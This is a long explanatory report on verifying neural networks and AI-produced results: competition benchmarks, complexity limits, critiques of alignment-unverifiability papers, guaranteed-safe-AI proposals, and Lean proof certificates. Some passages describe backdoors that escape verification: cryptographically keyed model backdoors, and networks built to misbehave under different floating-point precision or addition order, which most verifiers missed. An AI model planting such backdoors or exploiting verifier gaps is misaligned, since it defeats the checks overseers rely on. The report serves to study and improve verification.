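None of the competition's benchmarks involves a model that writes text. The closest is safeNLP, which tests small classifiers that could screen messages to a chatbot. One classifier detects users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions.

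A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The benchmark's proposers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the embeddings. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662.

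These proofs cover the small classifier but not Sentence-BERT. A rewording that the proposers did not try may have an embedding outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces. A proof about all rewordings would need a precise definition of a rewording and would have to cover how the language model processes each one.

Members of the team behind NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, are developing ZonoGPT, an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes, that a verifier uses to enclose all the values a layer can produce.

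### Three hardness results

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with its size in the worst case. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. The search for a counterexample in a ReLU network is in NP because running the network on a proposed counterexample is quick. Katz and colleagues proved that this search is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in NP. A method that was fast for every ReLU network would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

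The search is hard because ReLUs can encode logical formulas. Let a and b be two statements, each 1 if true and 0 if false. The statement "a or not b" is false only when a = 0 and b = 1, so ReLU(b − a) equals 1 when it is false and 0 when it is true. A network can add one such term for each clause of a formula. The formula can be made true exactly when some choice of zeros and ones gives a total of 0. To exclude fractions, the network can also calculate a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 only when a is 0 or 1.

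The competition included 100 networks built on this principle from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools settled all of them. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns all possible formulas and does not establish how hard these 100 are.

Transformers can read inputs of different lengths, which can make verifying them much harder. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified type called a unique-hard-attention transformer. At each position, its attention selects the single highest-scoring position, whereas the softmax attention in ordinary language models takes a weighted average over many positions. They ask whether the transformer accepts at least one input, of any length. If "accept" means "give a forbidden answer", this is a basic safety question.

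They prove that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory exponential in the problem's size. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case in less than doubly exponential time. Checking whether two such transformers accept the same inputs is equally hard.

The proof uses the fact that a small transformer can check a very long count. Suppose it accepts only inputs of this form:

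0000a#0001b#0010a#…#1111b#

At each "#", attention finds the previous "#", and the transformer checks that the binary number has gone up by one. If the number has N digits, the input must contain 2^N blocks, although the transformer's size grows only polynomially with N. Attention can also find the previous block with the same number, so the transformer can treat the input as a table and compare each cell with the one above it. If each row records a computer's memory at one step, the transformer can check an entire calculation.

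For any n, Bergsträßer and colleagues use this method to construct a transformer whose size is polynomial in n but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that bound has 309 digits. Nobody could enter a prompt that long, and deployed language models have a maximum input length. With a moderate limit on length, a counterexample can again be checked quickly by running the model, so the problem is again in NP. There are still far too many possible prompts to test one by one.

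The problem's complexity also depends on details of the architecture. If attention covers only earlier positions and always breaks ties by choosing the leftmost position, the problem is in NEXP, a class contained in EXPSPACE. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave for future work the question of how compactly ordinary softmax transformers can represent such long counts.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every case correctly, however much time and memory it has. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Sälzer and colleagues that verification is undecidable for certain softmax transformers whose numbers can have any finite number of digits. Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits. If input length is also limited, a model has finitely many possible inputs, so verification is decidable in principle.

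| System | Question | Difficulty | What has no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Does any input in a box violate a linear condition? | NP-complete | Network size |
| Unique-hard-attention transformer | Does it accept any input? | EXPSPACE-complete | Network size, input length |
| Softmax transformer with unbounded precision | Does it accept any input? | Undecidable | Input length, number of digits |
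| Arbitrary computer program | Does its behaviour have a given property? | Undecidable | Memory, running time |

### Theorems that alignment cannot be verified

Several recent papers use such results to argue that nobody can verify alignment, the property that an AI system acts in accordance with human intentions or values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) draws a narrower conclusion than other papers. It argues that the hardness results limit the prospect of a single general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use, but accepts that particular systems and properties may be easy to verify.

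*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines an AGI as a system that can run any computer program and modify itself without restriction. The first part of the argument applies Rice's theorem, the result in the last row of the table. Suppose a perfect safety checker existed. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M and then does something unsafe. If doing nothing counts as safe, the new program is unsafe exactly when M finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

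This argument applies only to a checker that must work for every program, so it does not show that any particular program is impossible to check. Suppose a system calculates a number y and, as its last step, outputs the smaller of y and 2.5. The output never exceeds 2.5, whether y comes from two ReLUs or from a large language model, and the proof takes one line. The example shows that a system can be arbitrarily complex and still have a provable property. It does not show that alignment is easy to verify, because a simple final step can enforce few of the properties that people mean by alignment.

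Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can in principle check any one finite system, but argues that this does not help because no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite configurations. A company that wants to release one model on known hardware does not need a certificate for all configurations. Exhaustive search would take far too long in practice, but the theorem does not rule out a shorter proof for that model.

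In the second part of the argument, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can always predict whether a safe self-modifying system will still be safe after its next change, and infers that lasting safety can be certified only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. The conclusion does not follow, because if every new version keeps the final step that limits the output to 2.5, one proof covers all versions, even if the system keeps changing forever. Developers can also check each new version before using it. Gumbau Mezquita would rightly reply that such a system no longer modifies itself without restriction, but developers can choose to impose the restriction.

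Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a limit on verifying single outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Any fixed, sound proof system has a threshold n such that it cannot prove, for any case, the combined statement "this case complies with the policy and its complexity is greater than n". Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity.

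The proof does not support this conclusion, because all the difficulty is in the second half of the statement. Suppose the policy limits a car to 50 km/h, and each case consists of a camera image and a speed command. The image may contain millions of unpredictable pixel values, and it may be impossible to prove that no short program could print it, but checking that the commanded speed is at most 50 km/h takes one comparison.

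In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) assumes that capable systems can represent any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, and counts a system as safe only if no input leads to catastrophe. Yao then shows how to turn any logical formula into a system that is safe exactly when the formula is always true. Verifying perfect safety is therefore coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for showing that no counterexample exists. As with ReLU networks, the result concerns the family of systems as a whole, and many systems in it may still be easy to verify.

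Yao extends the theorem to systems with a small permitted error rate, but only when that rate is below the smallest nonzero error rate a system could have. A system that meets such a standard makes no errors, so the extension adds nothing. Yao also argues that a standard of one failure in a billion is low enough for the theorem to apply to any sufficiently complex system. But the limit below which the theorem applies shrinks exponentially as systems become more expressive. If the limit were 2^−100, for example, one in a billion would be far above it, and the theorem would not apply.

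Yao considers worst-case analysis appropriate for advanced AI because capable systems search for unusual situations and exploit them. This is a good reason to want guarantees that cover the worst input. But the hardness theorem is about the worst system a verifier could receive, and a system that searches for unusual inputs is not necessarily among the hardest to verify.

The worst case matters when a developer may have deliberately hidden harmful behaviour in a model. Yao describes a model with a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a secret key. A verifier without the key would have to break the cryptography to find the backdoor. A buyer who receives a model from an untrusted supplier therefore cannot count on a verifier to find such a backdoor, even if it works well on models from ordinary training.

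## Why can a system with a proof still fail in use?

A developer can prove a property of a network and still see the finished system fail in ways that a faster verifier would not prevent. The deployed software may round its numbers differently from the function in the proof. The verifier may have a bug, the property may leave out something important, or the system's surroundings may behave in a way nobody modelled.

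### Rounding and the order of addition

Most proofs about networks concern real numbers, which can have any number of digits. Computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Single precision, a common format for networks, keeps 24 binary digits. The next number it can represent after 16,777,216 (2^24) is therefore 16,777,218. As a result, the sum of three numbers can depend on the order of addition:

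(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer rounds 16,777,217 back to 16,777,216, and the 1 disappears. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so both lines give 1. But the 1 disappears there too if 2^53 replaces 16,777,216.

Each neuron in a network adds up many products. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and calculate them in parallel. The order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in each batch, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

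Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to contradict a complete verifier. They trained robust classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then used the verifier to find the point in the surrounding box where the classifier came closest to changing its label. They made random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixel values near that point until the real software gave a different label.

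Jia and Rinard found misclassified images for each of five ways of computing a convolution, a standard operation in image networks, even though every image lay inside a box where MIPVerify had ruled out misclassification. They also proved that borderline cases exist for practically every classifier. If an image changes gradually from one that is robustly a "3" to one that is not, the safety margin goes continuously from positive to negative, so at some point it is positive but smaller than the rounding error.

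Errors this small don't threaten an ordinary image with a wide margin. A verifier could also require a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error, but someone would have to calculate that error for the deployed software. The danger is greater when someone has designed the network to exploit rounding.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built such networks. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed software could produce. To test verifiers for practical soundness, they took a robust digit classifier and added a "detector" neuron whose output depends on rounding. The simplest detector computes the three-number sum above. The hardest to catch adds 512 ones and a huge number such as 2^53, then subtracts the huge number. Adding from left to right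 gives 512. If the computer starts with the huge number, every 1 disappears and the total is 0. This activates a hidden part of the network that makes it give wrong labels.

One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in single precision but only 0.11% in double precision. Another, running on a graphics processor, got 0.11% right when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten. These backdoors are triggered by how the computer runs the network, so the attacker does not need to alter the input, whereas the backdoor that Yao describes requires a secret key in the input.

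Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups, with 100 images for each network:

| What activates the hidden behaviour | Activated on real software? | Set-ups that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| A different precision | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| A different order of addition (easy to detect) | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| A different order of addition (harder) | Yes | 4 of 10 |
| A different order of addition (hardest) | No | 0 of 10 |

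Szász and colleagues tried the last network in eight environments, and it never misbehaved. They argue that a verifier should still detect it because nobody can list every order in which a complex computer might perform the operations. That standard is sensible for a buyer who distrusts the supplier, but stricter than most developers need for a network they trained themselves.

They suggest fixing the order and precision of every calculation in the deployed software and making the verifier follow them exactly. They proved that interval bounds then contain the deployed output. This guarantee does not hold if the order is unknown or varies between runs, and they do not provide such a verifier. Another option, which Jia and Rinard recommend, is to convert the network to whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition does not matter as long as no total becomes too large for the format.

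Rounding also affects the rules of the verification competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the property's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute a slightly looser version of it, and both could be right. In 2026 the organisers required each counterexample to lie exactly within the input limits, and they ran the network on it with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output clearly violated the property, any tool that had claimed a proof lost points. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but tools that had claimed a proof lost none. The standard program also rounds, as Ladner and colleagues point out, so the rule makes verdicts on borderline cases repeatable but cannot determine which answer is true of the exact function.

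### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they contain bugs. A false counterexample is easy to detect by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to spot. On most benchmarks nobody knows the right answers in advance, so if one tool wrongly reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the error goes unnoticed.

SoundnessBench, a benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team, addresses this problem with planted counterexamples that the usual gradient search is unlikely to find. A tool that reports a proof of a property with a planted counterexample has made a mistake. The 2026 competition used 60 SoundnessBench problems. SuperSimple, which relies on gradient search, found none of the counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT on eight problems and α,β-CROWN on one.

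A tool can do well on SoundnessBench and still have bugs that the benchmark doesn't reveal. The test networks use only a few standard operations, such as convolutions and ReLUs, and none has an attention layer. SoundnessBench therefore cannot show whether ACT's 200 proofs about vision transformers are correct.

The organisers' error count is easy to misread because the 1,135 penalties in the main track include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong answers. Agate, an unfinished tool, received 955 of the penalties. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. Agate received 661 penalties on the safeNLP benchmark, which has 662 false properties, so it probably recognised nearly all of them but wrote out the counterexamples incorrectly.

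The other 180 penalties went to seven tools, including 94 to NeuralSAT and 58 to nnenum. The published totals do not separate false proofs, which could lead someone to deploy an unsafe network, from bad counterexamples, which mostly waste time.

The competition counts as proofs some answers that were not intended as proofs. SobolBox runs the network on many sample inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports that the property holds if none violates it. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers counted 204 of them alongside the proofs from other tools. NNV and n2v include a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

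Users would need to trust the verifier less if it wrote out each proof for a separate program to check. For the small network with two ReLUs, the proof that y never exceeds 2.5 could list the three final cases from branch and bound, with the bound on y in each. The checker has to confirm that the three cases cover the whole box and that each bound follows from the weights and the input limits. It does not have to repeat the verifier's search for those cases, so it can be a short program that people can inspect or even prove correct. It can also calculate with exact fractions, so that a rounding error in the verifier does not lead it to accept a false proof.

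Proof files for large networks can be long because the proofs may need to cover a very large number of cases. The competition does not yet require such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. Even a checked proof applies to the exact function, and the deployed software still differs from that function.

### What the property leaves out

A verifier cannot check whether a property expresses what the people who wrote it wanted. For example, local robustness is defined by distance in pixel values, which is a poor measure of how similar two images look. Suppose a verifier has proved that a prediction stays the same for changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value. Making every pixel brighter by 10/255 is barely visible, but the proof does not cover the brighter image. Nor does it cover an image moved sideways by one pixel if the move turns a black pixel at the edge of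 an object white, a change of 255/255.

Extending the proof to a larger box of images around the input does not help. If every colour value may change by up to 255/255, the box contains every possible image, and no useful classifier gives every image the same label.

Developers can instead specify the kind of input change they care about, such as slanted handwriting. One competition benchmark uses a generative model, a network that produces images, to slant handwritten digits. The benchmark connects this model to a digit classifier and treats the two as one network. The verifier must prove that the classifier is right for a range of settings of the generative model. Several tools solved all 72 problems. The proofs cover every image the generative model can produce within that range, but checking whether real slanted handwriting looks like those images requires data.

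Boxes for text omit even more. Each safeNLP box surrounds the 30-number embeddings of a few versions of one sentence. Suppose a box surrounds 20 versions and a user types a 21st of the same kind. For each of the 30 numbers, the new version has a 2/21 chance, or about 10%, of having the highest or lowest value of the 21, which would put it outside the box. If the numbers varied independently, the new version would be inside the box only about 5% of the time. The numbers may be related, which would make the figure higher, but a box around a few examples can easily exclude the next one.

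The box also includes points that may not correspond to any sentence. If each point had two numbers instead of 30, the smallest box around (0, 0) and (1, 1) would also contain (0, 1) and (1, 0), which may be unlike any real example.

The safeNLP properties also cover only one kind of error, missing a sentence the classifier should flag. Each box surrounds such a sentence, for example a user asking whether the chatbot is a machine, and the classifier must flag every point in the box. A classifier that flagged everything would satisfy all 1,080 properties but be useless as a filter. People also want the chatbot to answer the question truthfully, and flagging it doesn't ensure that.

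Other benchmarks have similar gaps. One tests an object detector, and its property holds if at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the right object. A detector could satisfy it while also reporting objects that are not there. Another benchmark tests whether a generated picture shows a car at the requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the benchmark compares that estimate with the requested distance. If the estimate is wrong, the property can hold even though the picture shows the car at the wrong distance.

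### A model of the surroundings

Most of these properties relate a network's inputs to its outputs, but people usually care about the consequences of those outputs. A proof about consequences needs a model of the network's surroundings, such as how the two aircraft move for ACAS Xu.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turn this idea into a general proposal. A "guaranteed safe" system has three components besides the AI. A world model describes the effects each output would have. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification in the world model, ideally with a proof that others can check.

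The definition also accepts an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches a true bound as computation increases. Such an estimate can still be wrong when someone relies on it, so it is a much weaker guarantee than a proof. The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier can show that the AI's outputs are acceptable.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a specification. Imagine two runs of the world model with the same random events. In one run the AI is in control, and in the other it does nothing. The specification is

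P(some person v comes to harm with the AI but not without it) < 1/10,000

The comparison prevents the AI from being blamed for accidents that would have happened anyway. But the formula counts an event with one victim the same as an event with a million, and it leaves out harm that the AI could easily have prevented. It also requires a mathematical definition of "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is difficult to define for a chatbot, because whether its advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world.

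They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions remain implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that people wrote |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
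| 5 | None needed; the specification covers every possible world |

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and some parts of self-driving cars. For more complicated surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write the models as programs for people to audit.

### Is the world too complicated to model?

The most obvious objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose an AI provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. They conclude that the AI will meet the specification in reality with probability at least

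(1 − ε)^n

For 1,000 steps, the guarantee is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. A proof inside the model cannot establish the value of ε, so someone has to estimate it by comparing the model with data, and those data may not resemble the conditions in which people will use the AI.

Their next argument is that an AI can cause a catastrophe by carrying out a complicated plan only if the world is predictable enough for the plan to work. If so, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This is plausible, but a model accurate enough to make one plan work may not be accurate enough for a safety guarantee, which has to cover every route to harm. An AI's knowledge of the world may also take a form that people cannot audit. And the argument doesn't apply to accidents, which require no plan.

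Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Road tests, for example, assume that other drivers will not change their behavior around self-driving cars. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it does not show that people can write down enough of them to prove anything useful about a system that deals with the general public.

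Even perfect knowledge of the laws of physics would not be enough to predict outcomes, because they also depend on the initial state of the world. For instance, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physics alone. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and propose inferring such facts from data, with cautious allowances for what remains unknown. A guarantee of drug safety would therefore depend on biological evidence as well as proof.

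People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can list a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the verifier can check the specification for all of them. The set is hard to choose. If it includes everything a pedestrian could physically do, such as jumping in front of a car at the last moment, it may be impossible to prove that any moving car is safe, but if it leaves out sudden jumps, the proof does not cover them. Proofs of this kind are most convincing when engineers can physically limit what happens, for example by keeping people out of the area where a robot works.

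### How ARIA changed its programme

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Under the original plan, set out in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, advanced AI models would help experts write world models and specifications, search for proofs, and train controllers that are easier to verify. A "gatekeeper" would allow a controller to operate only if a separate program had checked the proof. Possible uses included balancing electricity grids and designing clinical trials.

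With this plan, ARIA aimed to answer three doubts. The first was whether anyone can specify real-world safety formally, and ARIA planned to build modelling tools to do so. The second was whether an AI that provably meets such a specification can compete with one that doesn't, so ARIA planned to train a controller that was safer and performed better in simulation. The third was whether organisations would use such an AI, so ARIA planned to put a system into real use.

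ARIA had set aside £18 million for the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme, but had stopped that part by November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that several AI models in a row had exceeded expectations, so many of the abilities the programme needed would probably arrive without a dedicated team. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would reject every applicant for the main grant.

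In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

The larger change of purpose is giving up on an early agreement to restrict AI. Dalrymple had hoped that governments and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The 2024 thesis suggested that this could be in everyone's interest if the necessary technology took less than 15 years to develop and delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. The aim now is to make verified systems cheaper and more common, whether or not anyone agrees to restrict other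 AI.

The first focus is cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier US military research programme in which software with formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Software is a more promising place to start than a hospital or a power grid because much of a program's environment is other software and a processor, which both have written descriptions.

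ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page currently lists a funding call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and to state which attacks they assume. A separate team will then try to break each system. If an attack succeeds despite a correct proof, the proof may have omitted a needed property or relied on a false assumption.

ARIA's new thesis still lists physical systems, including power grids, medical devices and industrial controllers, as later applications. Neither the interview nor the thesis attributes the change to a failed attempt to model such systems. But the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and its original question, whether a gatekeeper can make a complex physical system measurably safer at an acceptable cost, remains open.

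Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, human effort will shift to the specifications and assumptions. The programme is developing tools that help people find unusual cases and hidden assumptions, and run-time monitors that check whether new observations fit the model. Ammann's open questions include how far these methods depend on the AI systems being reliable and aligned. A proof checker will reject a false proof from an untrustworthy AI. But if the same AI helped write the world model and left out a hazard, the checker could still accept a correct proof that doesn't account for that hazard.

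## Can one output be proved correct when the system that produced it cannot?

Suppose someone asks a language model for the factors of 8,633, and it answers 89 × 97. Nobody has proved that the model always factorises correctly, but anyone can confirm this answer by multiplying the two numbers. The check works whether the model calculated the factors or guessed them. It also stays easy for numbers with hundreds of digits, where finding the factors can take far more work than multiplying them.

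Even this check needs a careful specification. The answer 1 × 8,633 has the right product but is no help, so the checker must also require both factors to be greater than 1. A check also cannot make a poor model useful, because if every answer is wrong, the checker rejects them all and the user still has no factors.

### Programs that check other programs' answers

In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan defined a program checker, which tests a program's answer to one input without proving anything about the program in general. The checker may run the program on other inputs. If the program is correct on every input, the checker must accept the answer with high probability. If this answer is wrong, the checker must reject it with high probability.

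Rūsiņš Freivalds had already found a check of this kind for matrix multiplication. Suppose a program outputs C as the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B. The checker picks a column r of random 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing AB by the schoolbook method takes n³. If C has a wrong entry in column j, changing only the jth entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr, so the two can be equal for at most one of those values. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/2, and it passes 20 independent rounds with probability below one in a million. These bounds hold for every pair of matrices because the probability is over the checker's random choices, not over a distribution of inputs.

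Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in the 1990s, leaves the hard work of proving a program safe to its supplier. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for instance that the program reads only certain parts of the memory. The supplier attaches a formal proof that the program complies, and the recipient checks the proof with a short program before running the supplied one. If someone tampers with the supplied program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still complies. The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier, so the supplier could be an AI model.

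### How Lean checks a proof from an AI model

Lean, a proof assistant, combines a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs with software that checks them. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The check doesn't depend on where the proof came from, so a model can find it by any method, including trial and error.

Every proof starts from axioms, and most mathematics in Lean relies on the same three. A model that could add its own axiom could assume the theorem instead of proving it. Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, including any use of "sorry", and a reader should check that list before relying on the theorem.

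The reader also has to check the statement being proved. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous. If a, b and c had to be positive and n had to be a multiple of 4, Lean would accept a proof, but only of a case that Fermat himself could prove.

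### What a certificate covers

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a good example of the difference between a formal theorem and its consequences. It concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. To find the influence of a variable, flip it, square the change in the polynomial's value, and average over all inputs. In the polynomial

0.1 + 0.5·x₄ + 0.2·x₁x₂ + 0.1·x₃

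flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ = 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture states that some variable always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d its degree, however many variables there are.

According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), a research system running a non-public Anthropic model at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) had a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean accepted that proof and a later, stronger version.

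This theorem about polynomials has a consequence for quantum computers that depends on two older results that people proved on paper. One is that a quantum algorithm that reads its input T times answers "yes" with a probability given by a polynomial of degree at most 2T. The other is that an ordinary computer can estimate such a polynomial on most inputs by repeatedly reading an influential variable. Together with the theorem, they rule out exponential savings in the number of reads for yes-or-no questions about random inputs. Aaronson (2026) points out in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that this doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring, although one widely shared post declared the dream of quantum supremacy dead.

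Aaronson had not yet understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone through it. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explained it for human readers within days. Proofs often have a certificate before people understand them. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, it had a Lean certificate, but apparently no human had yet understood it.

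Lean code that accompanies a paper may not cover its main result. The Xena Project counted 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

A certificate is also not evidence that the steps in the written proof are right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the proof in the paper. The theorem can still be proved, since a model may find a different argument while translating the paper's proof into Lean.

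Large certificates can be hard to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena Project's author could compile it only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A theorem's statement can also be long. Axiom, an AI company, proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

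### When the kernel has a bug

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The proof checker Lean accepted it because its kernel skipped a check on certain definitions. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the bug report. Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the false proof, but only in a week-old version that had a different bug.

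Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes the episode as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers, and knows of no case of one catching an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura points out that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs in two programs. Both are right about the facts, but users are still better off running several checkers and keeping them up to date.

Lean now comes with con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. Users still have to trust three things: the official kernel, which checked that proof; the consistency of a standard set theory, which the proof assumes; and the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, which may have bugs (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge published in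 November (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). That proof is 17.4 million lines long (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

### Programs with proofs

A computer program is an unusual output because it produces outputs of its own. A proof that the program meets its specification covers every input the specification allows, even though the model that wrote the program remains unverified. The specification consists of preconditions on the inputs and postconditions on the results. Dafny and the Rust verifier Verus search for much of the proof automatically, while Lean needs a more explicit proof.

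| Published | Benchmark | What the system received | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Vericoding, in Dafny | Specification | 82.2% |
| 2025 | Vericoding, in Verus | Specification | 44.2% |
| 2025 | Vericoding, in Lean | Specification | 26.8% |
| May 2026 | VeriContest | Specification and code | 13.82% |
| May 2026 | VeriContest | Description in English | 6.76% |
| October 2026 | VeriContest | Specification and code | 100% |
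| October 2026 | Translated Rust programs | Specification and code | 52.7% |

The 2025 figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding*. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,006 problems from programming competitions to test the writing of code, specifications and proofs separately. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems and correct specifications for 57.16%. It had one attempt at each proof. On a subset of 200 problems, ten independent attempts raised its proof success rate to 20.5%, while ten rounds of repair using the verifier's error messages raised it to 48.5%.

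Agents that use such feedback have since solved the proof part of this benchmark. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports Lean proofs of every theorem, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. In *Eureka* (2026), which uses the 189 tasks of VERINA, general-purpose models proved at most 19.6% in up to 128 attempts, while agents that revised their work using Lean's feedback all proved at least 84.7%. Newer problems are harder. EasyProver, the agent in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), proved or refuted everything in VERINA but proved only 1,054 of 2,000 statements about translated Rust programs. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since all 2,000 were candidate specifications.

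Proving real software correct also requires working out what the program should do. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues in Python projects. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and to touch a point on each of its four sides. Without the second condition, a box that was far too large would pass.

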